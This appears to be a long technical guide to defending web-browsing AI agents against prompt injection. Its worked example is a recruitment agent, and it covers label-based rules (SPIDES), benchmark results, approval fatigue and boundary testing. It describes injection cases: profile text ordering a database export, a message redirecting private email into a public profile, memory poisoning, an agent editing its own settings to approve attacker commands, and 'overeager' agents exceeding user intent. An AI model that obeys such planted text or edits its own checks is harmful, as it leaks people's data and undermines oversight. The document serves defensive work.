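SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, adds confidentiality labels and rules for each browser action. The user first lists trusted sites, which must include every site where the user has an account. The operators of those sites label page elements with two attributes, one for integrity and one for permitted readers. An element without its own labels inherits them from the nearest labelled element around it. If no surrounding element has labels, the element counts as trusted and public. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

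The execution layer copies the labels into the accessibility snapshot and keeps a label for the model's context, which starts as trusted and public. Writing I for integrity and R for the set of permitted readers, it hides an element if

(I_ctx = Trusted and I = Untrusted) or R_ctx ⊈ R

where "ctx" marks the label of the context. The last part is true when someone who may read the context isn't allowed to read the element. The model receives a variable, such as `[var_1]`, in place of the hidden text.

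The model can put a variable into a tool call without reading it, and the execution layer fills in the real text. The model can also query a quarantined model about the variable, and the answer becomes another hidden variable. To read the text itself, it can call `inspect_variable`. If the text is untrusted, the context becomes untrusted too, and its permitted readers shrink to R_ctx ∩ R. These changes last for the rest of the session.

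### The two policies

Before each action, the execution layer checks one or both of two policies. The trusted action policy, P_T, prevents untrusted text from influencing a consequential action, meaning one that uses the authority of the user's account:

P_T holds if I_ctx = Trusted and every argument of the call is Trusted

The permitted flow policy, P_F, keeps private data with its permitted readers:

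P_F holds if o_el ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx

Here o_el is the origin of the element the agent wants to use, and R_arg is the set of readers permitted for every variable in the call.

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | None |
| Filling in a box or choosing an option without submitting | P_T or P_F |
| Clicking, submitting or opening an address on a trusted site | P_T |
| Clicking, submitting or opening an address on any other site | P_T or P_F |
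| Running the agent's own code | Never allowed |

If an action fails its requirement, SPIDES asks the user. The rule for clicks is stricter on trusted sites because the user's accounts are there. A click can delete a record in the recruitment database, but on an unfamiliar site with no login the main danger is that the click sends data to the site's owner.

"P_T or P_F" is a form of robust declassification. As *Flowsh* (2026) explains, private data can go to someone outside its list of readers only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it. The recruiter can therefore ask the agent to paste a private note into another site, but instructions in a hostile profile can't make the agent do this.

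### A profile page in SPIDES

Suppose the networking site labels its pages, and the recruiter has saved a private note beside a candidate's profile. The model receives this:

```
heading "Candidate profile"
text "Job title: [var_1]"
text "About: [var_2]"
text "Your note: [var_3]"
```

The job title and the "About" text are untrusted and public. The note is trusted, but only the recruiter and the networking site may read it. The "About" text contains a hostile instruction to export the database.

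The agent opens the database, which P_T allows because the context contains nothing untrusted. It then types `[var_1]` into the "Job title" box. P_T fails because the title is untrusted, but P_F holds because anyone may read it. Finally, the agent clicks "Save candidate". The context is still trusted and the call cites only a button, so P_T holds. Neither the title nor the hostile instruction reached the model.

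Revealing the other variables first would change what the agent can do without the recruiter's approval:

| Revealed to the model | Typing `[var_1]` into the database | Clicking "Save candidate" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
| The private note | Ask the recruiter | Allowed |
| The "About" text | Allowed | Ask the recruiter |
| Both | Ask the recruiter | Ask the recruiter |

After revealing the note, the model could be passing on something from it, and the database isn't one of the note's permitted readers. After revealing the "About" text, the model could be under the attacker's control, so it can't use the recruiter's account on its own. It can still type the title because the title is public.

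A false job title still gets through, because a label can't show whether a claim is true. The database also doesn't store the label with the title. When the database later displays the record, its supplier has to mark the title as untrusted again. Otherwise a colleague's agent would read it as trusted text.

### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues built a benchmark called MicroNet to test SPIDES. It has 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine, and every element has a correct label. It also has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which move data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are designed to misuse the user's account and half to leak private data. The hostile text appears on attackers' own sites, in posts on trusted sites, and in frames such as advertisements.

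The researchers ran every test five times with each of five models. No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Depending on the model, 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks succeeded against untrusted content masking (UCM) and 53% to 73% against SOPGuard.

These are worst-case rates. Whenever a hostile instruction reached the main model, the researchers replaced the model's response with a fixed series of actions that carried out the attack, even though Claude Opus 5.5 might have ignored many of those instructions. The SOPGuard figures therefore show how many of these particular attacks get through once the model has been fooled. They don't estimate how often a user would be harmed, which also depends on how often an attack reaches the agent and fools it.

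The zero for SPIDES is more informative because it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. However, the researchers assumed an ideal user who refuses every request that an attacker has influenced, and a tired recruiter might approve some of them.

All of UCM's failures came from six data-injection attacks. The researchers couldn't script responses to these in advance, so they used the model's real responses, and 43% to 63% of the attempts succeeded. UCM's overall attack success rate is low mainly because there were 50 instruction attacks, all of which it stopped. With equal numbers of both kinds of attack, the rate would have been about 22% to 32%.

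The researchers also modified UCM so that its quarantined model could return free text that stayed hidden from the main model. This version also stopped every attack, but it completed fewer ordinary tasks than SPIDES. The next table combines the results for tasks that did and didn't depend on hidden data.

| Model | No defence | SOPGuard | SPIDES | UCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 86% | 68% |
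| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 77% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 67% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 69% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 82% | 56% |

SPIDES lowered the scores of three models by 5 to 11 percentage points. It helped Opus 5.5 because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some responses when the model could see login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that content from the main model. A task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES and $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

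SPIDES's designers also built MicroNet and gave it labels that were correct by construction. The test is good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how SPIDES would perform on sites with missing or mistaken labels.

### Two cases that origin rules get wrong

In one MicroNet task, the agent checks whether a discount on a speaker is genuine, which requires carrying the product's name from a deals site to a shopping search engine. SOPGuard required approval in all 25 runs because the name crossed between origins, even though it is harmless. SPIDES required no approval in 21 of the runs. A ban on crossing origins is therefore not necessary for security, and it interrupts legitimate work.

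It isn't sufficient either. In one attack, a direct message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile there. No data crossed between origins, so SOPGuard didn't intervene, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES blocked all 25. It would have let the agent type the address into the profile box, because both were on the same site. But the change needed a click on "Save changes", which P_T forbids once the context contains the hostile message.

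### What "by design" depends on

Zverev and colleagues write that SPIDES prevents these attacks "by design", but this depends on several conditions. Most importantly, site operators must label their pages correctly and keep the labels up to date. The researchers compare the labels to the information that sites already provide for screen readers. Labelling may not take long, since Nikolić and colleagues covered all the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit with 15 to 30 selectors per site.

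They also had a model write the selectors from the structure of each page, with all the text removed so that hostile text couldn't influence it. The model found every type of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Such errors can let attacks through. When the researchers wrongly marked the element containing the attacks as trusted, the success rate against UCM rose from zero to 6%, compared with 17% against an undefended agent. The 6% and 17% figures come from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and have wide margins of error.

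SPIDES makes missing labels more dangerous because it treats an unlabelled element on a trusted site as trusted and public by default, which is the opposite of fail-safe defaults. If the database supplier adds a box for referees' comments and forgets to label it, the agent will treat strangers' comments as trusted and free to share. The recruitment company could reverse the default for its own agent, so that unlabelled elements count as untrusted and private.

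The company can also label the two sites' pages itself, without waiting for the sites to publish labels. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab with a proxy that added tags to its pages. The company's execution layer could do the same for a profile page and a candidate form, though somebody would have to update the selectors after each redesign.

The list of trusted sites must also be correct. If the recruiter leaves the database off the list, SPIDES treats the candidates' records as public and stops applying the strict rule to clicks there. If the recruiter adds a dishonest site, its owner can label hostile text as trusted. The recruitment agent needs only two sites, so its list is easy to check, but a general assistant's list could include hundreds. An attacker who can use a bug in a trusted site to rewrite its pages can also rewrite the labels.

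SPIDES works only for agents that read text. It hides elements by removing them from the accessibility snapshot, but a screenshot would still show them, and canvas applications such as Figma may have no elements to label. UCM covers elements on the page itself, so it also works with screenshots. The recruitment agent's scope already forbids screenshots.

### Label explosion

Labels become less useful as an agent reads more, a problem security researchers call label explosion. If a model's output inherits the labels of everything the model has read, then after a long session all of its output is untrusted and hardly anyone is allowed to read it. The rules then block nearly every action or require the user to approve it.

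*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists some possible remedies, all of which are still research problems. Researchers could estimate how much information from each source an output contains, or remove one source and see whether the agent still chooses the same action. They could also examine the model's internal workings to trace each source's influence directly.

For now, designers can keep the context's label from getting stricter by hiding text in variables, as FIDES and SPIDES do. Starting a fresh session for each profile also resets the label, so the recruitment company has another reason to do it.

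A designer can also make exceptions by treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, which is called endorsement, or by releasing selected private data, which is called declassification. FIDES endorses yes-or-no answers, which are too short to contain an instruction. Such an answer can still determine whether an agent rejects a candidate or makes a payment, and UCM's failures on MicroNet came from answers of this restricted kind. SPIDES makes no exception for short answers, so revealing even a "yes" drawn from a profile makes the context untrusted. That seems the better rule for actions with serious consequences.

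### Leaks through choices and within one site

An agent can reveal private information without copying any of it. Denning called this an implicit flow and illustrated it with a one-line program, `if a = 0 then b := 0`. If b wasn't zero beforehand, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even when the program leaves b unchanged.

The recruitment agent could do something similar. Suppose the recruiter asks it to revisit only the candidates whose private notes say "shortlist", and the networking site shows people who has viewed their profile. A candidate who gets a second visit can guess what the note says. SPIDES would allow the visit, because the notes are trusted and opening a page on a trusted site requires only P_T. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks either. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would have forbidden almost every publicly visible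 action once the agent had read anything private.

SPIDES also can't distinguish between readers on the same site, because its reader lists contain origins, not people. If the recruitment database also publishes job adverts, P_F would let the agent type a private salary into one. If a hostile profile had caused this, P_T would normally stop the click that publishes the advert. But if the model had misunderstood the recruiter, the context would still be trusted, so the click would go through unless the agent's account lacked permission to publish.

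The protection against attackers also assumes that typing has no effect until someone submits the form. Many web applications save changes as the user types. On those sites, the attack on the public profile could have succeeded before the agent reached the "Save changes" button. The company can test for this by typing into a dummy record, closing the page without saving, and reopening it to check whether the text is still there. If it is, the execution layer should apply P_T to typing as well as clicks. The agent would then need the recruiter's approval to enter even an ordinary job title.

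## Deciding when to ask the user

SOPGuard asks the user what to do when it finds text crossing between two sites. SPIDES asks when an action breaks one of its policies, and Vardanyan's label check asks when a button is labeled "delete". Designers leave these decisions to the user because code can't know whether the user wants an unusual action, and refusing all of them would make the agent much less useful.

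An approval overrides the rule, so the recruiter becomes part of the trusted computing base. If a hostile profile makes the agent propose a harmful action and the recruiter clicks "Allow", the attack succeeds.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, meaning that people who saw more requests paid less attention to each one. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of requests. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

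A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of all requests. To measure attention, someone has to plant a dangerous request and see whether the user notices.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

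The testers had no code of their own to lose, so real programmers may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer it compared with the testers. But the testers had as little at stake early in a session as later, so the decline is harder to dismiss.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background did better. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Those who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven actions. They had far fewer requests to read than a programmer does, all in plain language. Some of the extra actions were also fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved.

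Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the share at roughly 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step. This helps when an agent gradually strays from its task, but a recruiter would have no time to stop a single click that exports the database.

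### Replacing the user with an automated reviewer

The safest way to reduce permission prompts is to rule out the dangers they guard against. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84% this way.

Anthropic also uses a model to review actions in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some actions skip the review, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder, where the programmer can undo the change. For everything else, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve, or the pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an injection. A fast check flags doubtful actions, and a slower check then reasons about them.

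The system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It caught about 83% of a set of real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That set had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misread something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

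In the August study, the reviewer blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, many more than the testers did. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had allowed. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

These results are a good reason to use an automated reviewer instead of a tired person. They don't justify letting it approve an export that the agent's account has no permission to make, because an 11% miss rate is far too high when one miss could expose the whole candidate database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

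### Predicting what the user would say

Software can also learn a user's preferences and answer for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data the assistant would share with a tool, participants could always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it.

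A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need. Participants shared this data 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't.

The team then built a model to predict the "always" and "never" answers. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions and some background, such as how much the person values privacy. It also uses the answers of people with similar preferences, through collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products.

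| Test | Accuracy | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions from the user | 66.9% | 100% |
| Decisions from one to four earlier queries | 77.7% | 100% |
| Full history | 85.1% | 100% |
| Full history, confident predictions only | 94.4% | 25.9% |

Participants had allowed 69% of the requests in this data, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right that often. Without any history, the model did slightly worse. With the full history, it still approved about 15% of the requests that users would have refused. It was right only 63.6% of the time on employment details, which make up much of a candidate's record.

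Accuracy here also means agreement with the user, so a perfect predictor would repeat the user's mistakes, including the oversharing that Wu and colleagues observed. Prediction may suit personal preferences, such as whether to share a favourite film with a streaming service. But the recruitment company has duties to its candidates, so it shouldn't base their privacy on one recruiter's habits.

### Approvals as a budget

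If attention declines with each request, a designer should treat approvals as a limited budget. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, measure how well an agent works within such a budget:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes two without asking, one after a single approval and one after three approvals, and fails the last. Its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 60% and its TCR@3 is 80%.

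This measure changes how much strict rules seem to reduce task completion. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier results in which deterministic rules, which code applies the same way every time, reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison was uneven because the protected agents had to finish without any approvals, while the undefended agents could take any action as if someone had approved it.

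In the paper's own test, every agent had to meet the same security standard. The simplest agent met it by asking the user before every consequential action. The results below are for o3-mini, which is now an old model.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Labels data and asks only when an action breaks a policy | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 50.1% |
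| Prudentia, the new design | 59.1% |

On this measure, information-flow rules make an agent more independent, because the code can show that many actions are safe without asking anyone.

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the model which actions would break a policy, so the model can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task. But if the user overlooks an injection in the email, the agent can follow the injection too without asking again. Endorsement therefore suits a short text that the user reads in full, and a recruiter shouldn't use it for a candidate's profile.

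### Why fewer approvals aren't necessarily safer

Zverev and colleagues found that, on MicroNet, SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 user approvals for each task it completed, while SOPGuard needed 0.22. SOPGuard needed fewer because it only checks data that crosses between sites, but more than half of the attacks succeeded against it.

For a fair comparison at equal security, the other defences also had to ask the user whenever they couldn't rule out the same harms. SPIDES then completed more tasks than SOPGuard and untrusted content masking on every model, with up to eight approvals allowed.

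The averages also depend on the task. On correctly labelled pages, the recruiter would probably get more requests from SOPGuard than from SPIDES, because SOPGuard would ask about every profile.

Both research teams assume an ideal user who refuses every request an attacker has influenced. If each decision were independent, a real recruiter who refused 90% of malicious requests would still have a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer than 90%.

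### A procedure for the recruitment agent

The company can sort the agent's possible actions before it writes any requests:

1. Refuse anything the task never needs. The recruiter shouldn't see a request to export the database, because showing one gives an attacker a chance of approval.
2. Allow anything the task routinely needs, if code can limit it to the right record and someone can undo it.
3. Use a short delay for changes that are easy to reverse but that the recruiter might want to stop. Yan suggests a countdown during which the user can cancel.
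4. Ask only when the recruiter is likely to know something that the code doesn't.

People find it hard to refuse things in advance. Another group in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action. For private data, "never" would have blocked nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The company should therefore decide what to refuse instead of leaving that to each recruiter.

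| Decision | Actions |
|---|---|
| Refuse | Export or delete records, open another candidate's record, open webmail |
| Allow | Read a listed profile, fill in empty fields in that candidate's record |
| Allow after a delay | Replace a value that the agent entered earlier |
| Ask | Replace a value that a colleague entered |

A colleague may have learned something by phone that isn't on the profile, so it's worth interrupting the recruiter to ask about that entry.

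The company can then set a limit on requests, perhaps five a day for 40 profiles. If the agent exceeds it, the company should look for a rule to settle the common cases and leave the remaining profiles for the recruiter to enter by hand. Code should also end the session when one profile causes several refusals, or an attacker could wear the recruiter down with repeated requests. Claude Code's auto mode similarly returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

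The user can make some decisions at the start of the day. For example, the recruiter could approve the day's list of candidates once, before the agent has read any text from strangers. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, so these rates don't measure how many attacks they would catch.

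### What a request must show

A bad request might look like this:

```
The assistant needs your permission to finish
updating this candidate's details.

[Allow]   [Always allow]   [Cancel]
```

The recruiter can't tell from this message what will change or where the new information came from. If the model wrote the message, a hostile profile may have influenced the wording. With "Always allow", one hurried click would also grant permanent permission.

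Suppose a colleague has checked a candidate's certificate and corrected a false degree in the database. The candidate's profile still lists the false one, and the agent is about to put it back. A good request would look like this:

```
Replace a degree that a colleague entered?

Candidate:  Maria Novak, record 4127
Current:    BSc Logistics
            Entered by J. Patel, 12 November
            Note: "Certificate checked"
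New:        MSc Logistics
            Source: the candidate's own profile
Visible to: Recruitment staff

[Keep BSc]   [Replace with MSc]
```

The recruiter now has a real decision to make and the facts needed to make it. The execution layer should build the message from the pending change and the database records, without using the model's explanation. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the data's source and security labels, which an attacker can't alter. The message should say "the candidate's own profile" instead of "untrusted", which recruiters may not understand as a label. The code should also shorten and clearly mark any text from the profile, so that a candidate can't enter a degree that looks like part of the company's message.

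An approval should cover only the exact change shown on the screen. If the record changes while the recruiter is deciding, the code should cancel the request and build a new one. If the recruiter doesn't answer, the code should keep the current value and let the agent move on to the next profile.

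## Testing a design and deciding whether it may run unattended

The recruitment company now has a full set of limits and a short list of actions that need approval. Before the agent runs unattended, a reviewer should test the limits separately from the model.

### Testing the boundary

A model test measures how often the agent obeys instructions on hostile pages. In a boundary test, the reviewer assumes that the agent always obeys, and replaces the model with a script that sends whatever tool calls an attacker would want. The ceLLMate researchers tested their system this way, and Zverev and colleagues did much the same whenever a hostile instruction reached the main model.

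For the recruitment agent, the reviewer would use a copy of the database filled with invented candidates. One script tries to open a stranger's record and another tries to export everything. Each tries by click, by key press, by typed address and from inside a bulk call. The reviewer then checks the database and the network traffic to see whether any attempt succeeded. The reviewer should also run each script once with the relevant control switched off. If a script still fails, it is broken, and its earlier failure is not evidence that the control works.

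Scripts cover only the routes that someone thought of, so the reviewer should also read the code. Mudryi and colleagues found a way past Browser Use's check on permitted domains by examining its source code. A test that only counts obeyed injections could easily have missed this fault, because it was in the code that enforces the check. A short allowlist makes this reading much easier, because the reviewer can consider what harm each of the five permitted actions could do.

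The tests support different claims:

| Clean result | What the reviewer may claim |
|---|---|
| No success on a fixed set of attacks | This model, with these settings, resisted these attacks |
| No success by skilled attackers who adapt | These people found no way through in the time they had |
| No success by scripts that replace the model | These actions can't get through, whatever the model does, while the code and settings stay the same |
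| No harmful action on the allowlist | No single permitted action does serious harm, if the code enforces the list |

The company still needs to test a real model for harm inside the boundary. A script can show that the agent is able to type in the "Degree" box, but not how often the model would type the wrong degree.

### Faults in published tests

A company will usually rely on other people's model tests, and many of those tests are weaker than their headline figures suggest. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, shows how much a set of old attacks can miss. CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now a very old model, on the AgentDojo tasks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to write new attacks for that model. On the tasks they had held back,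 the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three environments that the testers hadn't written them for.

Trying each attack only once also understates the success rate. Across five malicious goals, the average rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. The goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average over such different goals is a poor measure of risk, so CAISI recommends looking at each one separately. The recruitment company should worry more about a 1% success rate for exporting the database than a 50% rate for misspelling a job title.

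Some tests also don't measure whether the user would notice an attack. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, trying to hijack each agent without alerting its user. They succeeded against every model.

A reviewer should also check which ordinary tasks a test includes. Zverev and colleagues point out that in WASP these tasks stay on one website. A defence that blocked all copying between sites would therefore seem to have no drawback in WASP, but it would make the recruitment agent useless. They also note that the browser tests in DoomArena, another benchmark, count an attack as successful when the agent opens the attacker's site, so they don't measure whether private data got out.

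An attack success rate means little without the number of tasks the agent completed and approvals it requested. An agent that refuses every action has an attack success rate of zero, and so does one that asks for approval before every click, if the testers assume the user never makes a mistake.

The last fault is letting a defended model help judge its own test. On MicroNet, code checked whether each attack had reached its goal, which is the right method. But in the data-injection attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models under test, played the careful user and decided whether the attacker had influenced an action that needed approval. The zero for SPIDES is therefore less certain for the six data-injection attacks than for the 50 that used instructions.

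### Eleven real attacks as a checklist

Attacks on real products are another source of test cases. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven and marks which of five security principles each violated, often more than one.

| Principle | Attacks | Example | Question for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | OpenAI's Operator copied private details from a logged-in site into a text box on an attacker's page | Where could text from a candidate's record end up? |
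| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a programming agent, used a testing tool to put its whole file system online | Can any tool do more than the task needs? |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed on hidden control codes in a model's output, and the user's terminal obeyed them | Does code check what the agent writes as well as what it reads? |
| Protecting trusted components from tampering | 2 | Amp, another programming agent, edited its own settings to approve an attacker's commands | Can the agent change its allowlist or its logs? |
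| Allowing for human error | 2 | A web page talked an agent into copying a malicious command and running it | What happens if the recruiter approves without reading? |

The counts are approximate because the paper's written descriptions don't always match its table. Counting from the descriptions gives 11, 7, 4, 3 and 1. The paper also uses "secure information flow" for both private data going out and hostile instructions coming in, so almost any prompt injection would fall under it.

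Ten of the eleven attacks come from Johann Rehberger's blog, so they may reflect what he likes to look for. The blog is also one of the paper's listed affiliations. The researchers judged which principles would have helped by reading accounts of the attacks. They didn't rebuild the products with the fixes and attack them again, and they concede that some of the fixes would be incomplete. The table is therefore useful for deciding what to ask about a design, but it doesn't show that the fixes work.

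One of the eleven is directly relevant to the recruitment database. A hostile page or document planted instructions in ChatGPT's saved memories, and the ChatGPT app for Mac then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. The recruitment company discards its agent's notes after each profile, but it keeps the candidate record, which other software may read.

### What official guidance asks for

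The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the US, Canada and New Zealand. It tells organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data.

The agencies also ask organisations to sort an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When a situation is unclear, the agent should stop and pass it to a person. The agencies recommend starting with little access, adding more in stages, and taking it back after failures.

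The guidance has no legal force and does not specify a tolerable attack success rate. For threat modelling, it refers readers to the security organisation OWASP, and its reading list includes OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026.

NIST, the US standards agency, is still drafting its own documents on agent security. NIST (2025) proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to single agents and to groups of agents. NIST (2026) is a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December.

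### Reviewing the recruitment agent

The agent runs on a separate machine with its own database account and reads 40 profiles a day. At this stage, the company also sets the database to stop that account from opening more than 50 records a day. As before, suppose the agent meets 200 hostile profiles a year. The reviewer assumes that every one of them takes full control of the model.

| What a hijacked agent could still do | Control | Assumption | Worst damage | Reversible? | How the company would notice |
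|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put false data in the attacker's own record | Four permitted fields, one save per profile | Staff verify qualifications before offering a job | 200 bad records a year | Yes, from the change history | A check of the candidate's certificates |
| Change other candidates' records | Code opens the right record, and the request rule refuses all others | The code matches profiles to records correctly | 50 records a day if the rule fails | Yes, from the change history | A nightly comparison of edited records with the day's list |
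| Steal other candidates' data | The same rule, plus the site allowlist and token check | No single bug breaks both | 50 records a day if both fail | No | A nightly comparison of opened records with the day's list |
| Copy a private note into a field the candidate can see | The agent's account can't view notes | The database can hide individual fields | One candidate's notes per hostile profile | No | Perhaps only when a candidate mentions it |
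| Replace a colleague's entry | The recruiter's approval, with at most five requests a day | The recruiter reads the request | Five lost corrections a day | Yes, from the change history | The colleague sees the change |
| Leave instructions for another agent | The database marks these fields as untrusted | Every other agent respects the mark | Everything the other agent can reach, perhaps all 50,000 records | No, once data has left | The other agent's logs, if at all |

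The company was willing to accept a chance of less than 1% a year that an attacker obtains more than 500 records. To steal other candidates' data, an attacker has to make the agent open their records and then send the data out, so both the record rule and the network controls must fail. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance each year of finding a usable bug in the record rule, and the same chance for the network controls. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. If one proxy enforces both, a single bug might defeat them together, and the chance could be close to 5%. The company should therefore run them as separate programs.

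The daily limit of 50 records adds a further margin, because the attacker would not pass 500 until the eleventh working day, and the nightly comparison should raise an alarm on the first.

The last row is the most serious because the damage depends on software outside the design. Suppose a colleague uses an AI assistant that can export the database, and an attacker's "job title" contains an instruction to do so. Limiting job titles to 80 characters gives the attacker less room but doesn't prevent this. A recruiter who pasted profiles in by hand could create the same problem, though a person would probably notice an instruction in a job title. Before launch, the company has to find every other agent that reads the database and either remove its export permission or block its access to these fields.

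If the company does that and hides the private notes, the agent may fill in empty fields unattended for candidates on the recruiter's list. It needs approval to replace a colleague's entry. For the first month, the recruiter should compare every new entry with its profile the same evening.

The original version, which worked in the recruiter's own browser, should not run at all, because one hijacked session could export all 50,000 records. Even if the model resisted 99.9% of hostile profiles, encountering 200 a year would give an 18% chance of a breach in that year.

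The unattended version may not meet the guidance's limit to "non-sensitive" tasks. With the notes hidden, the agent handles mostly information that candidates have published about themselves, but a cautious reader could still call any database of named job-seekers sensitive. The company's data protection officer should settle this before launch.

### What to test again after a change

The decision applies only to the design the reviewer tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents under changes in their models, tools and access.

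| Change | What might go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | More false entries or approval requests, or a model that is better at finding bugs | The model tests, and an attempt to break out of the sandbox |
| Redesigned site | A filter that matches the wrong part of the page, or a "Save" button that now also sends an email | All boundary scripts, on an invented candidate |
| New tool | A route around the existing checks | All boundary scripts, using the new tool |
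| New entry on the allowlist | Another place to send data | A review of everything the agent could do on that site |

The company doesn't need to repeat the boundary scripts when it replaces only the model. But a supplier can change its website without notice, so the company can run the scripts every night and suspend the agent if any script gets past the boundary.

Some changes to an agent require a completely new review. Kim and colleagues rate agents' flexibility on seven dimensions, including memory, tools and who defines the workflow. The recruitment agent is fairly inflexible, with a fixed workflow, known tools and a memory that lasts for one profile. If the company let it remember earlier candidates or choose its own tools, the table of remaining dangers would be out of date.

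### What the logs must hold

The nightly comparison works only if the logs are complete and the agent can't alter them. The joint guidance recommends recording tool calls, the information the agent retrieved and any change in its privileges. It says the agent should have no write access to the logs, and a person should approve any request to delete them. For the recruitment agent, the execution layer could send an entry like this to a separate server:

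```
Time:       4 December, 10:42:07
Session:    2291 (model 14, policy 6, allowlist 3)
Profile:    https://network.example.com/mnovak
Record:     4127
Proposed:   Replace "BSc Logistics" with "MSc Logistics"
Source:     Profile text, untrusted
Decision:   Ask the recruiter (colleague's entry)
Answer:     Keep BSc
Sent:       Nothing
```

Unlike a list of authorised requests, the source line shows that the change came from a stranger's text. An investigator can use the version numbers to find out which rules applied at the time. The server should also keep the snapshot that was given to the model, since the hostile text may later disappear from the profile. These snapshots contain candidates' personal data and possibly working injections, so few people should have access to them, and no AI agent should read them.

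The company needs a plan in case the comparison finds a record that wasn't on the day's list. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's actions. This excludes a hijacking by a hostile profile, but the steps still suit the recruitment company. It should end the agent's session, revoke its token, preserve the logs and restore any altered records. Then it should write a boundary script that repeats the attack, and keep the agent switched off until the attack fails.
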